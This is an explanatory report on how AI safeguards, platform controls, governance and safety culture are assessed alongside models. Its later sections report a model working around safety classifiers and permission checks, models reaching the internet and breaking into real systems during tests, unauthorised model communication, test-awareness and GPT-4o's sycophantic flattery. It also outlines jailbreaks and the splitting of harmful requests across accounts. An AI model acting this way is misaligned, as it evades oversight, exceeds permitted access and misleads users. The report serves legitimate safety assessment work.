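# Assessing AI safeguards, platform controls and safety culture, and not only models

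## What there is to assess: model, safeguards, platform and company

Assessing the safety of advanced AI means finding out what harm an AI system could cause and how well the precautions against that harm work. Most of this work concerns models. A model is a trained neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output. Customers almost always use a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), safeguards, tools, memory and settings.

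The difference matters because the same weakness does different damage in different products. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of models making things up. In a general-purpose model, the result may be a false claim about history. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent that can act may pay out the wrong refund.

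The AI system is part of a platform that includes accounts and monitoring, and a company runs the platform. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that outsiders should spend less time on whether a particular model is safe and more on whether the company behind it will cause a catastrophe. There is much to assess between the model and the company, since even the response to a single harmful request can depend on safeguards and platform controls.

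### One request through the layers

A person might open an account with a chatbot company and ask for an exploitable flaw in a popular open-source code library, along with a program that exploits it. Brundage discusses such requests because their wording alone does little to show whether the sender means harm. The library's own maintainers send much the same request when they look for bugs to fix. An assessor therefore begins with a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. In this case, it could describe a criminal with modest programming skill, a few hundred dollars and half a dozen accounts, who wants to break into businesses that run the library. Every defence would face a harder test if the attackers were a government's hackers instead.

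The first defence is refusal, which developers train into the model using examples of requests to turn down, so that it learns to decline similar ones. Refusal is one kind of safeguard, a measure that keeps a model's dangerous abilities out of use. Companies also call safeguards "mitigations", and many writers call them "guardrails". Model evaluation tests a trained model's capability (what it can do) and propensity (what it tends to do). Here, that means testing whether the model could find the flaw and write a working exploit if it tried, and whether it does so when a stranger asks.

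Evidence about a model's capabilities and evidence about its refusals come from different versions of the model. Refusals hide what a model can do, so testers measuring capability prefer a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the guardrails on a commercial product can obscure how capable the underlying model is. Testers measuring refusal need to know how often the production version complies across many phrasings, including jailbreaks (prompts built to get around the training). Transcripts from real use are also evidence. After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, an article described alleged conversations in which ChatGPT told the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The province's attorney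 general called the article shocking, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*. If the account is accurate, the model failed to refuse when it should have.

A classifier may stop an exchange even where the model would comply. Classifiers are often smaller models, with one checking the request before it reaches the main model and another checking the answer before it reaches the user. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, distinguish such external guardrails from those that training builds into the model, and give the external ones more weight. A classifier can miss a disguised request. It can also block the library's maintainers so often that managers loosen it, which helps the criminal. An assessor therefore needs to know both the share of harmful requests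 it catches and the share of harmless ones it stops by mistake. These rates are of little use if the classifier was switched off for the product in question, so the assessor also wants configuration records showing which filter ran, at what setting and on which traffic.

An attacker who splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests leaves the model's refusals and the classifiers little to detect. One account asks how a software library handles memory, another asks for a test program that makes it crash, and a week later a third asks what an attacker could do with such a crash. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that academics demonstrated this tactic before it turned up in real use. Catching it takes platform-level controls, which work across accounts and over time: identity checks, abuse monitoring, rate limits (caps on use) and bans. These controls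 fail when the monitoring does not link the accounts, or when a banned user returns within hours using a new email address. Assessors can check the platform's records of linked accounts, the time between first abuse and ban, and returning users. They can also open ordinary accounts and imitate an attacker, provided nobody at the company has exempted those accounts from the controls.

People have to review the alerts that monitoring produces. Brundage describes what an incident team might do at this stage, such as researching the email addresses behind a set of accounts, or asking a government whether to close a fraud network at once or watch it for a while. This work depends on information that isn't in the chat. Reviewers may have too many alerts or too little expertise, and the threshold for escalating cases may be too high. To check for these problems, an assessor would want to examine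 the alert queue and the decisions with their reasons, interview the reviewers, and re-judge a sample of closed cases.

The Tumbler Ridge case is also relevant to this layer. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the attacker's conversations but failed to warn police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). If the allegation is true, detection worked, and no test of the model would have found the failure, which was in the review that followed or in the rule for calling the police.

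Managers set that rule and choose the classifier's threshold, and some of them approved the release. This layer is called risk governance, and it consists of the roles, rules, records and decisions by which a company identifies, accepts or reduces risk. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Leaders could overrule sound advice to meet a launch date, or the committee could get its information too late to act on it. A published procedure cannot rule out either failure. Minutes, dated versions of the thresholds and a record of who objected would give assessors much better evidence of whether one had occurred.

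Outsiders seldom see such records, though a trial can reveal some of their content. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed (quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, 2026). The committee has therefore used its power, but two requests do not show how many releases it should have delayed.

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. For example, a reviewer may believe the threshold for calling the police is too high. Whether the reviewer says so, and whether a manager listens in the week of a launch, depends on the culture as well as the written policy. Assessors learn about safety culture mainly through surveys and confidential interviews.

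Some use of a model bypasses the customer-facing layers. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it, and staff may run such a system with wider permissions than any customer has. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. Governance documents do not always cover internal deployment fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between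 sandboxed research and external release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

Residual risk is the danger that remains once all these measures are in place. Multiplying the measures' failure rates can understate it. If refusals and classifiers each stop nine in ten harmful requests, multiplication gives one in a hundred getting through. The true share is higher if the classifier does worse on requests that got past the model, and a disguise that gets a request past one may well get it past the other. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own computer systems: attackers adapt and find a path through the holes in each layer.

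### Testing, assessment, verification and audit

The terms for examining these layers vary between fields. Xia and Zhu try to reconcile the vocabularies of AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists. They define testing as running a model or system on selected cases to see whether it behaves as expected. One example is sending five hundred disguised versions of the exploit request and counting how many get answered.

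Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" broadly, for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or a company, whether it is rigorous or informal and whether it uses public or private information. Reading a company's published policy and judging it weak is therefore an assessment, even if nobody has run any tests.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If a company states that its classifiers screen all traffic from a certain product, for example, an assessor could check this against the logs. This requires a definite claim, and Brundage and colleagues find that companies' claims about how well their mitigations work are often vague. An assessor can check a stated catch rate on a specified set of prompts, but not a Statement like "our safeguards are robust".

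From here on, an audit means an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The standard may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety framework, meaning its published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do when they reach certain levels. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence it can support. Other writers use the word "audit" more loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats an audit as a structured evaluation that identifies risks and improves transparency. Many of the audits it discusses consisted of outsiders sending queries, which this report would call tests.

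### Four kinds of access

What an assessor can find out depends on what access the company gives. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box. The right-hand column below applies the four terms to the exploit request.

| Access | What the assessor gets | Layers within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the resulting outputs | The deployed system as a whole; through ordinary accounts, the outward effects of platform controls |
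| Gray-box | A partial view of the workings, such as output probabilities or some activations (the model's internal signals) | The model's refusal and abilities, in more detail |
| White-box | Weights, all activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | The model in full; the classifiers too, if the company opens them in the same way |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, logs, source code, training details, internal test results, staff | Filter settings, platform monitoring, alert review, release decisions, safety culture |

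A tester with black-box access cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. Casper and colleagues point out that the tester also cannot study the filter separately. A company can ease the problem by letting the tester switch the filter on and off.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and results that reflect how that system behaves in practice. This argument holds as long as the tested system is the same one customers get. Brundage calls the risk that the two differ "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. Auditors need evidence from outside the system to check for it.

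White-box access gives an assessor more ways to test the model itself. Gradients show how small changes to an input would shift the model's output, so the assessor can use them to search for inputs that break the refusal instead of guessing. Further training on a few examples can bring back abilities that the refusal training had only suppressed. But even full access to the weights does not show whether anyone read the alert about the three accounts.

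Papers define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues allow a black-box tester to read the model's chain-of-thought, its written intermediate reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues count that as gray-box. Custom fine-tuning is white-box for Casper and colleagues and outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues. Readers who see one of these labels in an evaluation report should therefore look for a list of what the assessors had access to. They should also check how long the assessors had. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension, because assessors may learn less from full access for three days than from modest access for a month.

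Only outside-the-box access reaches the reviewers and managers directly, and it depends on the company's consent or on legal force. In October 2026 OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Only internal records and the people involved can show who looked at the flagged conversations and under what rule they acted. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a voluntary arrangement under which outside evaluators work in a secure environment on the company's premises and talk with employees.

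## Why assessment concentrates on models

Few outside assessors examine the reviewers and managers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. They found that assessors mostly measure what models can do and, increasingly, how models tend to behave. Assessments of safeguards, platform-level controls and safety culture are comparatively rare, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

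### How lopsided assessment is

The survey describes practice as of December 2025 along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. The imbalance towards models shows up under scope. When companies share non-public information with outside evaluators, the work usually concerns biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, or a model's tendency to deceive. Specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs do try to break safeguards, but these efforts often test how robust a single system is rather than whether the platform would notice an attacker who spreads a job over several accounts.

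Brundage and colleagues cite published work where it exists and otherwise rely on their own experience, so their survey is closer to expert testimony than to a count. That experience is relevant, since several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test frontier models. They also have a stake, because they call for more auditing and organisations like theirs would do some of it. A company could also have commissioned a confidential review of its culture without any of them hearing about it. Still, if 48 authors from across the field don't know of a kind of assessment, it is unlikely to be common.

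Other researchers' counts also suggest that assessment concentrates on models, though each covers something slightly different. A group at Google DeepMind collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of these tested capability, 9.1% looked at how people interact with an AI system and 5.3% looked at wider effects on society, the economy or the environment. The paper behind those figures, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), places filters and training data in the capability category alongside models. However, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that the technical tests concentrated on outputs and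 dealt less with classifiers, filters and training data.

Both reviews included only evaluations that had been applied to a generative AI system, so they would have excluded any assessment of a company, such as a survey of its safety team. The 85.6% is therefore a share of tests of the technology and its effects, and does not measure how often anyone assessed the organisation behind it.

More recent counts cover what companies disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence. Only four came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and 135 of the 240 safety-related entries had no public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, found that eight listed the kinds of safeguard they add after a model's main training. Three companies (Anthropic,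 IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. Companies may test more than they publish, so both sets of figures probably make safeguard testing look more neglected than it is.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used an OpenAI model to sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues in real-world use, such as medical advice, persuasion or misinformation. These percentages come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which miss papers that use other words, but the searches would have to miss a great many papers to change the conclusion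 that such research is rare.

### Good reasons for starting with the model

Anyone with an API key (a password that lets software send requests to a model) can question a model remotely, and a program can mark the answers, which saves a lot of time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that a light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Full red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, can take several weeks, as can studies of how much a model helps human volunteers. The specialists also usually try each scenario only once.

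Cheap tests are also easy to repeat. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told a workshop in June 2024 that automated evaluations are fast enough to run after every small change to a system, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Repeating a test makes comparison possible too. An evaluator who puts the same thousand questions to models from five companies gets five scores on one scale, whereas interviews with five safety teams produce notes that a colleague might read differently. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the same workshop that cost strongly influences which assessments people choose to do, and that concepts that are hard to measure tend to cost more to assess.

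Testing one model also helps to assess many products, because nearly all the agents in the index run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If a developer fixes a flaw that evaluators find in one of those models, the flaw is fixed in many products at once. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason for auditing the developers of models before the firms that build on them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which criticises the emphasis on models and argues that much of what companies call AI safety is really security, concedes that a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start.

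In practice, however, repeatability has limits. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. They also report that some API faults appear only after hours of testing. A score can therefore look more exact than it is. The AI Security Institute itself cautioned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

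It makes sense to do the cheaper test first, but cost is a poor reason for never doing the more expensive one. At the workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, gave an example from outside frontier AI. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Givens said that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

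Assessment can also concentrate on models without anyone deciding that it should. Under the AI Security Institute's early scheme, slower manual work began when automated tests found something concerning. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but an understaffed abuse team or a board committee that gets its papers late has no effect on a model's score, so a scheme like this would not prompt anyone to examine either.

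### Habit and access

Evaluators also choose methods they know. Rauh and colleagues blame the shortage of broader evaluations partly on an over-reliance on automated benchmarks, which AI practitioners find familiar and tend to favour. They add that fixing this doesn't require new methods, because researchers in human-computer interaction and the social sciences have had suitable ones for years. *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Northwestern University research centre CASMI, records a similar complaint from Schwartz, an official at the American standards agency NIST. Schwartz objected that the people who build AI were also planning the tests and analysing the results, from a purely computational point of view.

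These are judgements by people who know the field, none of whom surveyed evaluators about their training, but the size and make-up of the profession fit the explanation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, and the organisations they describe specialise in matters such as deception, biological risk or the internal workings of models. An organisation staffed by machine-learning researchers will offer machine-learning tests. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) points out that if assessors look only at the technical system, responsibility seems to lie only there too.

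Even evaluators with broader skills can study only what the company gives them access to. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, collected details of outside testing in late 2025, partly by asking the companies. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator got before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. The institute found no mention of external testing for the Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it looked at.

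In that time, the evaluators nearly always got a way to query a model. The deepest technical access the companies described was to a version with the filters switched off, or a helpful-only version. Evaluators can't learn from either version who reads the abuse alerts. Brundage and colleagues looked at the deepest collaborations they knew of, between leading companies and government institutes or non-profits, and found one staff interview among everything the evaluators had received. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies also keep user logs and reports of safety incidents from outsiders.

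Outside evaluators get access through private contracts, which they and AI companies negotiate case by case and seldom publish. These contracts determine what evaluators can examine as well as how long they have. If a contract covers four kinds of test on an unreleased model, the evaluators have no right to investigate the release process, even if they suspect a problem there. Some secrecy is justified because unreleased models are trade secrets and details of an attack can help attackers. But financial auditors and penetration testers handle equally sensitive material under controlled terms, so the need for secrecy alone does not explain why outsiders see so little of how AI companies work. Platform tests depend less on these contracts because outsiders can run them with ordinary accounts.

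### Vague claims, model-based laws and unwelcome findings

An assessor with access also needs something definite to check. Brundage and colleagues say the vagueness of companies' claims is one reason outside evaluators measure much more than they verify. Companies' safety frameworks can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of the time, which said that the exact thresholds and required safeguards for a group of capabilities that might pose serious risks were "not clear at present". Anthropic promised continuing assessment instead. That may have been honest, given how little anyone knew, but an auditor cannot find a company in breach of a threshold it has not set.

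Evaluators write a benchmark's questions themselves, so they can test a model whatever the company has or hasn't promised. Vague promises therefore push assessors towards models even when they would like to assess something else.

EU law also encourages a focus on models. Apollo Research (2024) quotes Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools that include benchmarks. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the Act, requires independent external evaluators to assess signatories' models, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. There are exceptions for models that are provably as safe as earlier ones and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code also contains wider practices for managing risk, but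 the requirement for external evaluation applies to the model.

Lawmakers had a fair reason to use training compute as a legal trigger. Brundage and colleagues note that rules often rest on imperfect proxies, such as the computing power used to train a model, because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A regulator can check an amount of computing power but has no equivalent figure for a company's judgement. However, a legal trigger also affects how companies spend their budgets. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, and interviewed developers. Only the developer can report some facts with authority, such as the working conditions of content moderators. Interviewees said these disclosures got low priority unless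 they helped sell the product or the law required them. The study covers social impacts such as bias and privacy, but developers probably treat evidence about risk governance similarly.

Reuel and colleagues also limited their study to models and excluded products built on them, reasoning that evaluating a product takes knowledge of its setting that model developers often lack. This limit was reasonable for a study that already covered 434 sources, but when separate researchers each make a defensible choice like this, the same area can go unexamined.

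A company often has less to fear from findings about its models than from findings about its managers. If testers discover that a new model gives dangerous answers, the developer can retrain it before launch and mention the episode in a system card (the report that accompanies a release) as proof that testing works. American and British government testers have found problems that developers then fixed in this way. A finding that managers overruled their safety staff is harder to resolve, since it concerns named people and could come up in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues make the related point that disclosing operating records may expose companies to liability.

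The company that would suffer from a critical finding also decides whether the evaluator gets access next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid conclusions that could lose them access to future models. Companies also have a say over publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish freely on tests of a released model, but needed its approval to publish work done before release, and that it had the final say over what went into the system card. This is evidence of incentives to withhold findings, but not that a company has buried any particular one. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, says only that companies "may lack incentive" to give the access that studies of their safeguards would need.

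Safety culture is also difficult to assess because the AI field has no accepted standard for judging it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent in AI for assessing a company's risk culture or internal processes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that safety-critical industries require people in safety roles to prove their competence, and that no comparable requirement exists for people who evaluate AI. Without a standard, a company can dismiss an unfavourable report as one consultant's opinion.

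The lack of a standard for assessing safety culture matters most in combination with AI companies' control over access, because a company can refuse an unfamiliar kind of audit without consequence. A missing standard does not by itself prevent assessment, since standards for testing models are also young and people ran benchmarks without them. But a standard makes an organisation's practices an acceptable subject for audit. Several leading AI companies already hire auditors to examine their internal controls for SOC 2, an established type of report on how a firm protects its customers' data. AI companies will therefore let outsiders look at how they work when the scope is familiar and customers ask for the result.

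### What changed during 2026

Assessors gained access most visibly at OpenAI, where embedded assessors can talk to employees. This is a real change from a single staff interview, but only one company has this arrangement. Claims also became somewhat easier to test. *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November, cites OpenAI's latest account of its safeguards, from training to deployment, as evidence that practice is extending beyond the model.

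Google DeepMind let outsiders critique a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one addressed whether a model was capable of scheming, that is, of secretly working against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the reviewers' criticisms. DeepMind acknowledged in the safety case that economic incentives to reduce oversight could undermine its conclusion. The reviewers objected that the case offered no organisational commitments or governance structures in response. They could make that objection because DeepMind had put the risk in writing.

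The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January give auditors a way to grade company-wide audits, but they remain a proposal. Meanwhile CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has drafted guidelines for automated benchmarks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) welcomes the guidelines but warns that tests which rely on API access and measure only accuracy will miss much of how deployed products behave. Better guidance could widen the gap between model testing and other kinds of assessment, because it would make benchmarks, already the most developed form of assessment, more attractive.

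Of the reasons for concentrating on models, habit and model-based legal triggers weakened least. *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) reported in July that many evaluations still focus on models or test components separately. *Position* made the same observation that month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes clear processes for escalating concerns inside organisations among its priorities. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives for companies to use them. According to its contents page, however, the report spends about three pages on system evaluations and at most one on system safety assessment.

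## What a model result says about the service built on it

Cost and habit explain much of the attention that models get, but there is also a strong argument for it. If a model cannot do a dangerous task even when experts try hard to draw the ability out, nobody needs a safeguard against that task, so it does not matter whether a classifier was on or whether anyone read the alerts. Researchers call this the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to.

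### When a model cannot do the task

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They begin with a scenario in which someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. Evaluators cannot let anyone attack real infrastructure, so they choose proxy tasks, such as exercises in which players break into a practice system. If the novice with the model still does worse than the apprentice, the company can claim that the model does not give this kind of help. Evaluators pick the easiest harmful scenarios because a model that is no use for those is unlikely to be much use for harder ones.

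Getting from "the model failed the tasks" to "the model could not cause the harm" takes several premises. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set them out roughly as follows:

- The testers are about as good as real attackers, and the model itself, at thinking of ways to cause the harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of the plans the testers thought of.
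- The model fails even after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of people doing the tasks, and fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability is there.
- The model will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns from experience or people modify it.

Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. The last premise is also uncertain, because people keep finding better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. They therefore propose a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, as OpenAI's early GPT-2 would, a few improvements are unlikely to make it dangerous. If the margin is thin, the company has to watch for improvements and withdraw the model if necessary, and it can withdraw the model only while it controls the weights.

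The safety argument depends on the company as well as on tests of the model. The template by Goemans and colleagues handles known kinds of cyberattack by listing them and testing for them. For attacks that don't exist yet, it relies on monitoring after release and on evidence that the developer would revise its safety case and respond effectively to a new threat.

The inability argument fails once a model has the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues expected models to reach this point, reasoning that AI able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

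Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two products that are one model with different safeguards. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring pathogens it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still judges the risk to be low, based on classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. An assessor cannot check any of these by testing the model's abilities.

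For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic still relies on the model's inability. It found the model short of original ideas and poor at strategic judgement, and no expert tester rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. But a claim of inability depends on the threshold Anthropic sets. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also says that its models may give significant help, so inability would have been much harder to argue under the old wording.

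### Released weights and misaligned aims

Model tests matter most when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or bans, and can train away its refusals. The useful test therefore measures the model at its most dangerous. As Goemans and colleagues point out, the developer can't take such a model offline once copies are circulating, so assessing it requires more foresight.

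Stolen weights cause the same problem, but a model test shows only how bad a theft would be, not how likely it is. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a premise of every argument that relies on a company's controls, so the risk of theft is a reason to examine the company's security as well as its model.

Concern about a model's own aims is a separate reason to test the model. If training has produced a model that deceives people or works around its instructions, every copy of the weights will have that tendency, and filters built to catch people asking about weapons may do nothing about it. Clymer and colleagues use the term "trustworthiness argument" for the corresponding defence, that the model could do serious harm but reliably won't. This defence requires good behaviour across a wide variety of tests and a reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

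That second premise is hard to support. Users may send rare inputs that testers never tried, or put far more effort into jailbreaks than testers did. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026).

Tests can miss rare behaviour even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. While monitoring use by its own staff, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If a model does something once in ten thousand outputs, a test with a thousand realistic prompts would miss it about nine times in ten. The tendency belongs to the model, but monitoring real use is more likely to find it.

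The damage such a tendency does also depends on what the model can access and who is monitoring it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and got into the real computer systems of three organisations. According to a letter from the US congressman Casar, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May 2026, but its significance was not reported up the management chain.

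### Four abstraction errors

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in older safety-critical industries, a safety case covers a system's environment as well as the system itself, and engineers maintain it until they decommission the system. A model result covers much less. Brundage and colleagues call a wrong conclusion about the whole an "abstraction error" when it comes from treating a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge by. They describe four ways to make this error, which can happen even when the test is perfectly accurate.

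AI companies run many systems at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools. An assessor who tests only the flagship may be examining the best-controlled system in the company, a problem that has been called portfolio blindness. A finding that Fable 5.1 blocks dangerous biology questions may not hold for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser filters for vetted users. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also had an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its predecessor Mythos 5, that had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing regular risk reports on all its models together, as well as a system card for each release.

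Configuration drift occurs when the settings around a model change but the model itself does not. A company might add a tool, relax a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model. Small changes to the system prompt can matter too. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so results with those instructions would not hold for a product without them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Results from tests run before that change would not have applied to the chatbot after it.

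Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. In July 2025 xAI discovered that Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one. The search turned up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Looking up an unknown fact is reasonable and the search tool worked as intended, so testing either one separately would probably have found nothing wrong. Neumann and Singh call the build-up of effects between components a "cascade", and argue that audits should study cascades directly as well as testing models. Testing only the model can also overstate the risk, since good controls may keep a model with alarming abilities low-risk.

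Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A company may guard its public product with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave its weights or training systems poorly protected. An assessor who attacks the product will be impressed by defences that a thief copying the weights never encounters. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they suspect that many other cases are not public.

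The four errors are their main reason for prioritizing the company over the model in assessments, though they accept narrower tests if the report explains how the part tested relates to the whole. They don't count how often each error occurs, but particular incidents help show what a model test could have caught.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

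The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Its safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, did not stop the release. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some in-house experts, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said this one felt slightly off. The experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in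 its release process measured it.

OpenAI had good numbers and a vague warning from experienced people. It released the model despite the warning, mainly because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

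The fault was in the model, and a model evaluation could have caught it. Evaluators could have asked the old and new versions to comment on a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each version approved. The incident is a good argument for model testing, as long as someone thinks of the right test.

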